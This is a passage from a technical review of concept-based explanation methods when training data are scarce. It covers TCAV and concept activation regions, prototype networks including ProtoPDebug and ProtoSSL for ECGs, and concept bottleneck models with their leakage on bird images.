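| Method | Expected score, weakly positive input | Variance, neutral input |
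|---|---:|---:|
| TCAV, one CAV from 400 examples | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| TCAV, average of five CAVs from 80 each | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV, matched to that average | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Both teams agree that a single ordinary TCAV score is unreliable for borderline inputs. Averaging doesn't require an estimate of $\tau_i$, which may be poor when there are few concept examples. If the estimate is good, the gradual score makes better use of the examples.

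So far the experimental support comes from bird photographs. Schnoor and colleagues tested ten attributes and ten species from CUB, using 40, 160 or 400 examples. The version matched to averaging had the lowest variance of the methods they compared, but it ranked the concepts almost exactly as averaging did. An analyst who only wants to know which concepts matter most may gain little from it.

The same experiment also showed a problem that the gradual score can't solve. Some attributes are common in certain species and rare in others, so a CAV for the attribute partly represents the species. To measure this effect, Schnoor and colleagues built a second reference vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. For some versions of α-TCAV, the error against this reference rose slightly as the budget grew, because the CAV had less random noise and settled more firmly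 on the wrong direction.

### When a stable CAV represents the wrong thing

Earlier evidence from images shows how much a CAV depends on where its examples come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier using two labelled collections, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103), and fitted CAVs for the same 32 concepts on each. The CAVs recognised their concepts well in held-out pictures from their own collection, but the two CAVs for a concept were on average almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction).

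Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the classifier's "corn field" predictions with a simpler method, based on correlations between concepts and predictions, "dog" was among the top concepts for Pascal but not for ADE20k. They suggest choosing concept examples that resemble the model's training data, but such examples may be unavailable for an unusual sensor or a rare disease.

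Concepts that occur together cause a related problem, called entanglement. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, generated pictures of simple shapes so that they knew which properties defined each class. In one version, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The CAV for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle", and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of that class's definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it was probably not relying on red. In a small dataset, two concepts can occur together by chance, and an analyst may have no examples that separate them.

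The choice of contrast examples can also change what a CAV represents. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs with 70 images per concept, more than twice as many as in the dumbbell test. Classifiers for clinical concepts such as irregular streaks reached only 50–65% accuracy with random skin images as contrast. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with contrast images in which experts had marked the concept as absent. But the CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then became unexpectedly similar, probably because they had the same contrast images.

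The resulting TCAV scores nevertheless looked convincing, because irregular features counted towards malignancy, as a doctor would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. But Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores. In the same network, CAVs for simpler properties such as dark borders reached 80% to 90% accuracy. Seventy images were enough for a dark border but were too few, or the wrong ones, for irregular streaks, which is good evidence against a universal minimum number of examples.

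An analyst also has to choose a layer. For one class of shapes, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the CAVs at both layers were more than 93% accurate. They then scored agreement across layers from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (unanimous). The average was 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in an ImageNet network, but 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less. More examples wouldn't necessarily remove such conflicts, because different layers may represent different aspects of a concept. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking which CAVs resemble each other.

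### Which concepts are worth the examples

Some concepts are hard to learn even from large collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a pretrained network's activations, then compared their performance with that of a scene classifier on its own classes. The median average precision, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for the concepts in the Broden collection and 37.5% for the scene classes. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while "shower", one of the concepts used to explain it, scored 18.8%. They argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, since a model that can barely detect showers is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by its shower.

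The comparison favours the classes, however, because the scene network had learned them directly, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on top of another network. The result still matters for small datasets, because if an explanation depends on a concept that is harder to detect than the class, the analyst may need more examples for the explanation than for the original task.

People prefer explanations with a limited number of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to find concepts in pictures and use them to guess a model's prediction. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had eight, but only 57% when it had 32. Most preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using at most 32. This limit mainly reflects preference, since participants guessed the prediction correctly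 about 64% of the time with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. It still means that someone with little data can concentrate on finding good examples of a few concepts rather than covering the 112 attributes in CUB.

### Concepts that a single direction cannot capture

A CAV may also fail because the concept doesn't lie along one direction. A network trained to tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart might place striped animals in two separate clusters, with lions and cows between them. No flat boundary would then separate striped from unstriped animals, however many examples the analyst collected. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, replace the flat boundary with a curved one that can enclose several clusters. A kernel function $K$ measures how close two activations are, and the density of a concept at activation $a$ is

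$$\rho_C(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(a, a_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(a, a_i^{-})$$

where $a_i^{+}$ are the activations of concept examples and $a_i^{-}$ those of examples without the concept. The density is positive where concept examples are more concentrated. In practice, a support vector classifier draws the boundary using only some of the examples, which saves computation. The replacement for the TCAV score, called TCAR, is the share of the class's inputs that fall inside the concept's region.

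Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAV and TCAR on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. TCAR's curved boundaries detected concepts more accurately on held-out examples, especially in deeper layers. Its scores also correlated more strongly with the true share of each class's inputs that had the concept, at 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 on the three datasets, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

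This second comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV is designed to measure how the model's output responds to a concept, while TCAR only measures whether the concept is present in the activations. If every picture of a ship also shows water, "water" can have a TCAR score of 1 for ships even if the water has no effect on the model's output. The higher correlations are therefore good evidence that the regions locate concepts, but not that those concepts affect the output.

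Crabbé and van der Schaar used 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it, so their results don't show whether a region's curved boundary would beat a CAV's flat one with 20 of each. With so few, the curved boundary could fit the individual examples rather than the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau found that computing time grows with the square of the number of random examples for regions, but only in proportion to it for CAVs. Going from 30 to 300 would therefore multiply the time by about 100 for a region and by ten for a CAV. For a small dataset, though, 200 examples of each concept are likely to be harder to obtain than the extra computing time.

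## Prototype networks trained on few cases

A prototype network uses patches of its training cases as explanations, so it doesn't need a separate set of concept examples, such as 200 pictures of stripes. When a class has only a few cases, the network has few patches to choose from, and those may not contain the features that distinguish the class.

### Ten prototypes from eight cases

Suppose a clinic trains a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class, and one disease has only eight x-rays. The first stage of training includes a term that brings patches and prototypes of the same class together:

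$$\ell_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \min_{p \in P_y,\ z \in \text{patches}(x)} \lVert z - p \rVert^2$$

Here $D$ is the training set and $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$. For each x-ray, only the closest pair of patch and prototype enters the sum, so the eight x-rays can affect at most eight of the ten prototypes at a time through this term. Only the classification error and the term that separates the classes affect the others.

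The network's layers also change during this stage, so the term can shrink because the patches move rather than the prototypes. Judging by how flexible large networks are, they can probably bring eight x-rays close to a prototype even if the matching patches have nothing medical in common. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence of good prototypes.

After projection onto the nearest patches of the same class, at least two of the ten prototypes must come from the same x-ray, because there are only eight x-rays. The prototypes can still all be different patches, since the eight x-rays contain 392 patches, 49 in each. But the projection formula also allows two prototypes to land on the same patch. The network then computes the same similarity twice, and a reader may mistake one piece of evidence for two.

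The closest evidence on how often exact duplicates occur in practice comes from larger datasets and concerns prototypes that are only similar. Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on about 31 cropped photographs per species from CUB, and on three other image collections. The prototypes lay close together in activation space and tended to respond to nearby places in a picture, so they carried much the same information.

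Projection may also reduce accuracy. The proof by Chen and colleagues applies only when projection moves each prototype a short distance, and a class with eight x-rays is less likely to have a suitable patch close to each prototype.

### Prototypes on backgrounds and artefacts

If all eight x-rays come from one machine that prints a mark in the corner, that mark reduces the cluster term as much as a lesion would. Researchers have seen this kind of failure in trained networks.

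Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, trained ProtoPNets on five bird species from CUB, with about 40 training pictures and two prototypes per species. For two species the network learned a prototype of branches, and for a third it learned one of the sky. They chose these species because their backgrounds misled the network most, so the experiment doesn't show how common this failure is.

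They also used 250 COVID-positive chest x-rays and 7,390 negative ones. Earlier research had shown that a classifier trained on these data relies on traces of how the x-rays were taken and on text printed on them. More x-rays from the same sources would carry the same traces, so the problem comes from the sources as well as the small number of positive cases.

Schlinge and colleagues measured background use more systematically. One of their 22 measures, background overlap, is the share of a prototype's highlighted area that lies outside the bird. ProtoPNet had the lowest overlap of the three designs, and ProtoPool, in which species share prototypes, had the highest. This makes sense because many species appear against the same sky or leaves. All three designs scored poorly on consistency, which measures whether a prototype highlights the same body part in different pictures.

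Chen and colleagues proposed removing background prototypes after training. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this on CUB, the procedure removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They think the removed prototypes, which presumably showed background, had helped the network classify birds. But the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before. Since the number of training pictures stayed fixed, these results don't show whether fewer pictures make the flaws worse.

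### Correcting prototypes by hand

ProtoPDebug, a procedure by Bontempelli and colleagues, lets a user reject bad prototypes. For each prototype, the user looks at the training pictures that activate it most, five in the bird experiments. If the highlighted area shows a branch or a printed letter, the program cuts it out and adds it to a list of forbidden patches. It can also keep a list of good patches. Further training penalises prototypes that respond to forbidden patches and rewards those that respond to good ones. The user then inspects the result again.

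To test ProtoPDebug, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of three bird species but not to the test pictures. With one forbidden patch per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on clean pictures. An older method, in which people mark the irrelevant pixels of individual pictures, did worse even when they marked every training picture.

Natural backgrounds were harder to correct. After the user rejected the branches for one species, the network learned a chain that the birds perched on instead. Two rounds of correction removed all the prototypes that the user objected to. The average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.56 to 0.62 on the five species. One species gained 0.16, while another lost 0.02. On the COVID task, with test x-rays from other collections, F1 rose from 0.26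 to 0.54, a large gain but still a poor score.

Ten prototypes with five pictures each give the user 50 pictures to inspect per round, which is practical for a small dataset. A ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes would require inspecting 10,000. The user must also recognise the problem, and an artefact in a heart trace is harder to spot than a blue square. Feedback also cannot supply missing cases. If none of the eight x-rays shows the disease clearly, the network will have no good patches to use even after the user forbids the bad ones.

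### Learning prototypes before the labels

The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* applied ProtoPNet to breast masses in mammograms and asked a radiologist whether the prototypes were good, responded to clinically valid areas and gave relevant explanations overall. It concludes that the method was effective and that its explanations agreed with the radiologist's view. To find out how few cases are enough, however, researchers need to train the same network on smaller and smaller subsets.

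In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the training set of a prototype network for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They knew of no earlier study that had done so. The only work they found on prototype networks with limited labels was by Santos and de Carvalho, who used a dataset of about 1,200 samples.

ProtoSSL learns prototypes from unlabelled ECGs and assigns them to diagnoses afterwards. It cuts each ten-second ECG into 19 overlapping one-second windows and compares every window with a bank of 1,000 prototypes. A prototype's score for the whole ECG comes from the best-matching window. Training makes the 1,000 scores similar for two ECGs from the same patient and different for ECGs from different patients. A second loss term keeps the prototypes apart, which should discourage duplicates.

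Song and colleagues pretrained ProtoSSL on the Harvard-Emory ECG Database. ECGFounder, another model trained on this database, used over ten million recordings. ProtoSSL's pretraining doesn't require diagnoses, but it does require a record of which ECGs belong to the same patient.

The labelled collection comes in at the next step. For prototype $k$ and diagnosis $l$, the method computes

$$Q_{k,l} = \frac{m^{+}_{k,l} - m^{-}_{k,l}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(v^{+}_{k,l} + v^{-}_{k,l}\right)}}$$

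where $m^{+}$ and $v^{+}$ are the mean and variance of the prototype's score on ECGs with the diagnosis, and $m^{-}$ and $v^{-}$ are those on ECGs without it. A high value means that the prototype separates the two groups well. An optimisation step then gives each diagnosis 14 prototypes, using no prototype twice, so that the total of these values is as large as possible. This takes seconds and requires no training.

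Each prototype is then projected onto the most similar window from the labelled ECGs that share the prototype's diagnosis, as in ProtoPNet. Finally, a logistic regression learns to predict the diagnoses from the similarity scores. The pretrained network can stay frozen throughout, or both it and the prototypes can be fine-tuned on the labelled ECGs before projection.

### Results with 256 labelled ECGs

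Song and colleagues tested the method on six ECG collections and reduced the training sets in steps to about 256 ECGs. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over diagnoses. For each diagnosis, this area is the probability that a model scores a random ECG with the diagnosis higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the results for a plain probe on a network with the same design and pretraining data but no prototypes.

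| Collection (full training set) | From scratch, full set | From scratch, 256 | ProtoSSL frozen, 256 | ProtoSSL fine-tuned, 256 | Plain probe, 256 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EchoNext (72,475) | 0.805 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.739 | 0.719 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG (78,470) | 0.805 | 0.655 | 0.662 | 0.728 | 0.668 |
| ZZU pECG (8,658) | 0.790 | 0.658 | 0.734 | 0.719 | 0.739 |
| PTB-XL (17,418) | 0.900 | 0.618 | 0.752 | 0.768 | 0.737 |
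| CinC Georgia (8,192) | 0.862 | 0.643 | 0.709 | 0.727 | 0.729 |
| CODE-15% (74,112) | 0.962 | 0.673 | 0.790 | 0.815 | 0.887 |

(The smallest PTB-XL set has 273 ECGs.)

Prototype networks and ordinary networks both lost a lot of accuracy when trained from scratch. With the smallest training sets, the prototype network was more accurate than an ordinary network trained from scratch on four of the six collections. The shortage of cases therefore seems to hurt neural networks generally, and prototypes don't consistently make the loss of accuracy worse.

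Fine-tuned ProtoSSL beat the prototype network trained from scratch on all six collections. But the plain probe beat frozen ProtoSSL on five of them, by 0.005 to 0.097, so using prototypes usually lowered accuracy. With fine-tuning, ProtoSSL beat the probe on two of those five, EchoNext and MIMIC-IV-ECG. But if the validation sets used to decide when to stop fine-tuning kept their full size, the fine-tuned models benefited from more than 256 labels.

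It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning without labels. Song and colleagues also pretrained prototypes using labels for 20 diagnoses from the Harvard-Emory database. On CODE-15%, whose diagnoses overlap with those 20, the frozen version of this supervised model scored 0.897, well above ProtoSSL. On the three collections with no overlap, ProtoSSL scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher after fine-tuning, but the supervised model's prototypes had already been projected onto the pretraining ECGs. When Song and colleagues skipped that projection for EchoNext, the supervised model scored 0.738 with 256 ECGs, almost the same as ProtoSSL's 0.739. With 512 or more ECGs, ProtoSSL still scored about 0.01 higher.

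### What projection costs

The 256 ECGs cover every diagnosis in a collection, and CinC Georgia has 50. Song and colleagues made sure that each diagnosis had at least one positive ECG, but some had only one. All 14 prototypes for such a diagnosis must come from that single ten-second recording. The value of $Q$ used to select them also depends on that recording.

One of their experiments on EchoNext comes close to isolating the effect of projection. They gave each of its 12 diagnoses 83 prototypes, so the model used 996 of the 1,000 in the bank. In one version, a prototype could move only to a window from an ECG with its own diagnosis. In the other, it could move to any window in the training set. With all 72,475 ECGs, the restricted version scored 0.824 and the unrestricted version 0.826. With 256 ECGs, they scored 0.720 and 0.741.

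Prototypes that didn't move scored 0.731 with 256 ECGs, so moving them to real windows was harmless in itself. Accuracy fell when those windows had to come from ECGs with the right diagnosis. Song and colleagues suggest this is because rare diagnoses have too few ECGs to choose from. The explanation needs the restriction, because otherwise a prototype for a heart defect could come from a patient without one. This is good evidence that projection reduced accuracy, although it comes from one collection.

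Exact duplicates are also unavoidable in this experiment when a diagnosis has only one positive ECG. An ECG has 19 windows, so at least 64 of the diagnosis's 83 prototypes must repeat a window that another prototype already uses.

### Whether people accept the prototypes

In a blinded study by Song and colleagues, seven final-year medical students judged prototypes from frozen ProtoSSL and from a prototype network trained from scratch. The students saw 20 ECGs from PTB-XL, five for each of four diagnoses: a heart attack affecting the front of the heart, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block, and premature ventricular contractions. For each model, they first judged whether the prototype was a good example of the diagnosis, then whether it convincingly matched the new ECG.

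| Judged good | ProtoSSL | Trained from scratch | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prototype alone | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25.0 points (14.3 to 35.7) |
| Prototype with the new ECG | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15.0 points (5.0 to 25.0) |

Both comparisons have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest the exact two-sided test can give with seven people, reached only when all seven favour the same model. The preference was therefore consistent among these students, but they came from one medical school and judged only 20 ECGs.

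Song and colleagues included only ECGs that both models had diagnosed correctly, so their study can't show whether a convincing prototype would help a doctor notice a wrong diagnosis or make the mistake easier to believe. They acknowledge that they measured acceptance rather than clinical usefulness. The models also used the full PTB-XL training set of 17,418 ECGs, so the students' ratings don't show how good the prototypes are when a model is trained on only 273.

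On PTB-XL, the model with the better-rated prototypes was less accurate, at 0.881 against 0.900. Another experiment shows more clearly that accuracy can be separate from prototype quality, since a classifier did fairly well with prototypes that neither people nor a training procedure had selected for being typical. Song and colleagues assigned random vectors to diagnoses at random, then moved each vector to the nearest ECGFounder activation from an ECG with that diagnosis. On the full EchoNext set, the classifier scored 0.788 with these prototypes, slightly more than the 0.785 it scored with prototypes found by clustering the same activations.

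### Whether pretraining removes the limit

Pretraining reduces the number of labelled cases needed for a given accuracy. On EchoNext, ProtoSSL fine-tuned on 4,096 ECGs matched the label-pretrained prototype network using all 72,475. But the method can reuse only patterns that occur often enough in the unlabelled pretraining data, and Song and colleagues say it can't transfer to waveforms absent from that data.

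The ZZU collection contains children's ECGs, but ProtoSSL was pretrained only on adults. Frozen ProtoSSL scored 0.776 on the full ZZU set, below the 0.790 of a network trained from scratch. Increasing the bank from 1,000 to 7,500 prototypes closed the gap. Song and colleagues think the larger bank had room for patterns that are rare in adults. A larger bank can't help with patterns that are absent in adults, and the one-second windows may miss rhythms that extend over several beats.

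Results were more mixed for sound. Song and colleagues pretrained ProtoSSL on AudioSet, a large general collection of recordings, using the patch design of AudioProtoPNet, a prototype network for bird sounds. After fine-tuning, ProtoSSL was 82.0% accurate on city noises, compared with 75.6% for a prototype network trained from scratch. It was also better at identifying speakers, but worse at recognising emotions in speech (59.1% against 60.6%). Song and colleagues used the full training sets, so the results don't show whether pretraining helps with only a few labelled recordings.

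For a hospital with 60 patients who have a rare disease, the benefit depends on what the large collection contains. If it includes many ECGs with waveforms like theirs, even undiagnosed ones, the network can learn those patterns before it sees the 60 patients. If the disease produces a waveform found almost nowhere else, the large collection helps little. In both cases, the prototypes a doctor sees can come only from those 60 patients.

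## Whether predicting through concepts saves or costs training examples

Pretraining reduces the number of labelled cases a model needs by using unlabelled ones, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is supposed to do so by learning more from each labelled case. For linear models, one can calculate how large the reduction should be.

### A bound for linear models

Koh and colleagues compare two ways of predicting a label from an input of $d$ numbers. The standard model fits one linear regression from the input to the label. The bottleneck model fits a regression from the input to $k$ concepts and, independently, another from the concepts to the label. The concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise with variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance $\sigma_Y^2$.

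The comparison concerns excess error, which is the mean squared error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. In a linear regression on $n$ cases, this is roughly the number of weights times the noise variance, divided by $n$. The standard model has $d$ weights to fit and faces both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about $d(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2)/n$. The bottleneck model faces only the concept noise when it learns from the input, which costs about $d\sigma_C^2/n$. (The $k$ concept regressions count as one here because the squares of the weights from concepts to label sum to one.) It then has only $k$ weights to fit against the label noise, which adds at most $k\sigma_Y^2/n$. Dividing the second model's total by the first gives the bound:

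$$\frac{\text{excess error, bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, standard}} \le \frac{d\,\sigma_C^2 + k\,\sigma_Y^2}{d\,(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2)}$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$, the bound is 110/1,100, or 0.10, if $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$, so the bottleneck removes at least 90% of the excess error. If $\sigma_C^2 = 10$, the bound is 10,010/11,000, or about 0.91, and the guaranteed saving is only 9%. The guaranteed saving depends mostly on how closely the input determines the concepts, since using one concept instead of ten would lower the first bound only from 0.10 to 0.09.

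The bound is a limit for large $n$, so it doesn't by itself prove an advantage on a small dataset. The exact formulas behind it require more than $d + 1$ cases, so they don't apply to a clinic with 80 recordings and 1,000 input dimensions. With a very large dataset, the bottleneck's advantage hardly matters. At 101,000 cases in the low-noise example, the standard model's excess error is about 0.011, on top of an error of 1.1 that no model can avoid. The advantage is large at sizes in between. At 2,000 cases, with an input variance of 1, the formulas give a total error of 2.20 for the standard model and 1.20 for the bottleneck.

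The proof also uses a separate set of $n$ cases for each of the bottleneck's two regressions. If all $2n$ cases had both an input and a label, a standard model could train on all of them, which would halve its excess error for large $n$. The two bounds would then double to 0.20 and 1.82, and the bottleneck with noisy concepts would do worse than the standard model.

### Knee x-rays and birds with less training data

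Koh and colleagues also retrained their image models on smaller random samples. For the knee x-rays, a sequentially trained CBM with about 25% of the data predicted arthritis severity about as well as a standard network with all of it. This is the best evidence that concepts can save training cases, but a quarter of the training set is about 5,300 x-rays. If Koh and colleagues sampled x-rays rather than patients, the sample probably included most of the 2,456 people in the training set. They also kept the training settings that had worked best on the full dataset, which someone with only a small dataset couldn't have found that way.

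The knee ratings are unusually helpful concepts because radiologists use them directly to decide the severity grade. Some also contain information about the grade because of how they were recorded. The project that collected the x-rays rated most features only in patients who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit, and the dataset records those features as absent for everyone else. A row of zeros therefore often means that the patient never reached that grade, which may account for part of the saving in training examples.

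Even at this scale, some concepts had too few positive examples for the model to learn. Koh and colleagues dropped eight features absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, because including them made the model predict the grade less accurately. Five per cent of the training set is about 1,070 x-rays, but in a hospital with 60 patients it is three people.

Predicting through concepts saved few training examples on the bird photographs. The jointly trained CBM was slightly more accurate than the standard network when data were scarce, but the independent and sequential versions were less accurate than the standard network at every training set size. On the full training set, the independent and sequential versions had an error of 24%, compared with 20% for the joint version and 17.5% for the standard network. One likely reason is that every bird of a species has the same attribute labels,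 so the attributes show which species share features but add nothing about an individual picture beyond its species label.

Koh and colleagues also trained a network on the full datasets to predict the concepts as a side task, without forcing its label prediction to go through them. On the x-rays its error was 0.425, between the sequential CBM's 0.418 and the standard network's 0.441. On the birds its error was 16.2%, the lowest of any model. Much of the CBM's benefit may therefore come from having more labels to learn from rather than from the bottleneck. However, users can change a CBM's prediction by correcting its concepts, which they can't do with the side-task network.

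### What the extra ratings cost

Koh and colleagues expect adding ratings to existing x-rays to be cheaper than adding new patients, and their knee result gives a rough limit on what the ratings can cost. If obtaining and grading one x-ray costs 1 unit and adding its ten ratings costs $r$, a CBM that needs a quarter as many x-rays as the standard model costs $(1 + r)/4$ times as much, so it is cheaper as long as $r$ is below 3.

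Doctors would still make more judgements in total, because giving eleven values to each of a quarter of the x-rays takes about 58,700 values, compared with 21,340 grades for the full set. The extra labelling can be worthwhile when new cases are hard to obtain. It makes little sense for bird photographs, which are easy to collect and for which the ratings saved few cases.

Independent training can also use some incomplete records that a standard network can't learn the grade from. X-rays with ratings but no grade can train the first part of the model, and old reports with ratings and a grade but no surviving x-ray can train the second.

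### Small concept sets and small samples

A stricter test compares a bottleneck with a plain probe on the same pretrained activations. In 2024, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, analysed this comparison for CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. Each concept is a direction in CLIP's activations, and the bottleneck keeps only the input's scores along $m$ such directions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the squared length of the part of the ideal weights that lies outside the concept directions. For noise-free linear labels, and inputs that vary equally in all directions, their theorem gives the expected error of the bottleneck as

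$$R_C = \left(1 - \frac{n(d-m)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right) R_{\text{probe}} + n\left(\frac{1}{d} + \frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\text{probe}}$ is the expected error of the plain probe. The first term is smaller when there are fewer concepts. The second is the penalty for what the concepts leave out, and it grows with the number of examples. A good concept set is therefore small but omits little that matters for the label.

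However, the formula can't be exact for ordinary linear regression. If 20 concepts determine the label completely and there are 40 examples, the 40 noise-free equations are enough to find the 20 weights. The error should then be zero, but the formula gives a positive value. The proof replaces the pseudoinverse of a product of two matrices with the product of their pseudoinverses, which isn't valid in general.

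The main conclusion still holds under standard regression theory. In one case, the activations are normally distributed with 512 dimensions, and 20 concepts leave out a fifth of the squared length of the ideal weights. On a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1, the bottleneck's expected error with 40 training examples is 0.41 and the probe's is 0.92. With 500 examples, the errors are 0.21 and 0.02. Using an incomplete set of concepts can therefore reduce error when examples are few but increase it when there are many.

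Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found this pattern in experiments. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they used between 40 and 10,000 training images and sets of 20, 30 or 50 concepts. Smaller concept sets worked better when there were few training images, and larger sets worked better when there were many. On collections of birds, food and textures, the bottleneck beat a linear probe when there were fewer than ten images per class, but the probe overtook it as images were added. CLIP scored the concepts in every picture, so nobody had to label them by hand.

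These results support the claim that concepts can beat a plain probe when examples are scarce, but the reason is uncertain. To choose the CIFAR-10 concepts, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar measured how much each reduced error on a split of the training set, which has 50,000 images. If they used the whole set, the bottleneck trained on 40 images also benefited from thousands of other labels. They also appear to have fitted the CIFAR-10 models without regularisation, the usual protection against overfitting, and a regularised probe might have done better. Replacing 512 numbers with 20 could also help even if the 20 had no meaning. A test with arbitrary directions would show how much of the gain depends on the concepts.

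### Misleading backgrounds

In a small dataset, the background can easily match the label by chance, and a model may learn the background instead. Predicting through concepts offers some protection if the concepts occur in several classes. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting each bird species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test images, while the CBMs misclassified 48% to 50%.

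Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained models to tell cats from dogs on 1,700 pictures from MetaShift, a collection that sorts pictures by context. Indoor dogs and outdoor cats were rare or absent in the training pictures. Models using concept scores were more accurate than those using CLIP's full activations, and the advantage grew as the imbalance became more severe. The researchers had checked by hand that the list of concepts included none about the surroundings, which requires knowing which features might mislead the model.

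In another 12 MetaShift tests, the objects appeared in new contexts, and the bottleneck usually beat the probe by more than ten percentage points. But each test contained pictures from only one of the two classes, so a model that always chose that class would have scored 100%. In a more informative test with ten classes, the bottleneck was trained on 750 CIFAR-10 pictures and correctly classified 78.8% of pictures from another collection, compared with 70.4% for the probe. The MetaShift experiments tested the effect of new contexts rather than of fewer examples, since the training set for cats and dogs stayed at 1,700 pictures.

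### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Most datasets have labels for only some of the concepts that matter, so an ordinary CBM loses information or leaks it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept more room. Their model computes two vectors for concept $i$, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the predicted probability $\hat p_i$:

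$$\hat{\mathbf c}_i = \hat p_i\,\hat{\mathbf c}_i^{+} + (1-\hat p_i)\,\hat{\mathbf c}_i^{-}$$

A user corrects the concept by setting $\hat p_i$ to 0 or 1, which selects one of the vectors. During training, the program makes such corrections at random a quarter of the time so the model learns to respond to them.

On a face-recognition task with 256 classes and labels for only six concepts, this model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts. A model can therefore perform well with an incomplete set of concepts, but the experiment didn't test what happens when only some cases have concept labels, as in a hospital where a doctor has rated 20 of 60 patients.

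The vectors can also contain more than the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on 28 of the 112 bird attributes, then used a linear classifier to predict the other 84 from its concept vectors. The classifier was 94.3% accurate. They took this as a sign that the vectors were interpretable, but it could equally be a sign of leakage. All birds of a species have the same attribute labels, so vectors that identify the species are enough to predict the other attributes.

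### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Leakage has a formal definition. A concept score $\hat C_i$ leaks information about the label $Y$ when

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true concept and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A yes-or-no concept can carry at most one bit of information. A score between 0 and 1 can carry more, because the difference between 0.83 and 0.86 may help to identify the species even though both mean "probably red". Mutual information is hard to estimate from a limited sample, so researchers often measure leakage by training a classifier to predict the label from the concept scores alone.

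Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, used such classifiers to examine models trained on CUB, a collection of bird pictures. They first tried to predict the species from the attributes marked in each picture. The best classifier was 37.5% accurate, while concept models commonly exceed 70%. A model that relies on the attributes could exceed 37.5%, because one non-expert labelled each picture, an image model can detect finer differences than a yes-or-no label records, and the classifier had only about 30 training pictures per species. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the models' accuracy comes from something other than the attributes.

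High concept accuracy was another warning sign. The species-wide labels used for training agree with the labels for individual pictures only 82% of the time, partly because a wing or leg may be out of view. A model that predicted only what each picture shows would therefore score about 82% against the species-wide labels. The CBM scored 95%, which it could achieve by recognising the species and predicting its typical attributes.

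Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. A linear classifier used the resulting scores to predict the species:

| Area available to each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
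| 33 by 33 pixels, trained jointly on species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Most of the drop in species accuracy came with the first restriction, which suggests that the scores had relied on information from elsewhere in the picture. Joint training (last row) made the scores better at identifying the species but much worse at identifying the concepts. The network changed along with the size of the area, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of area exactly.

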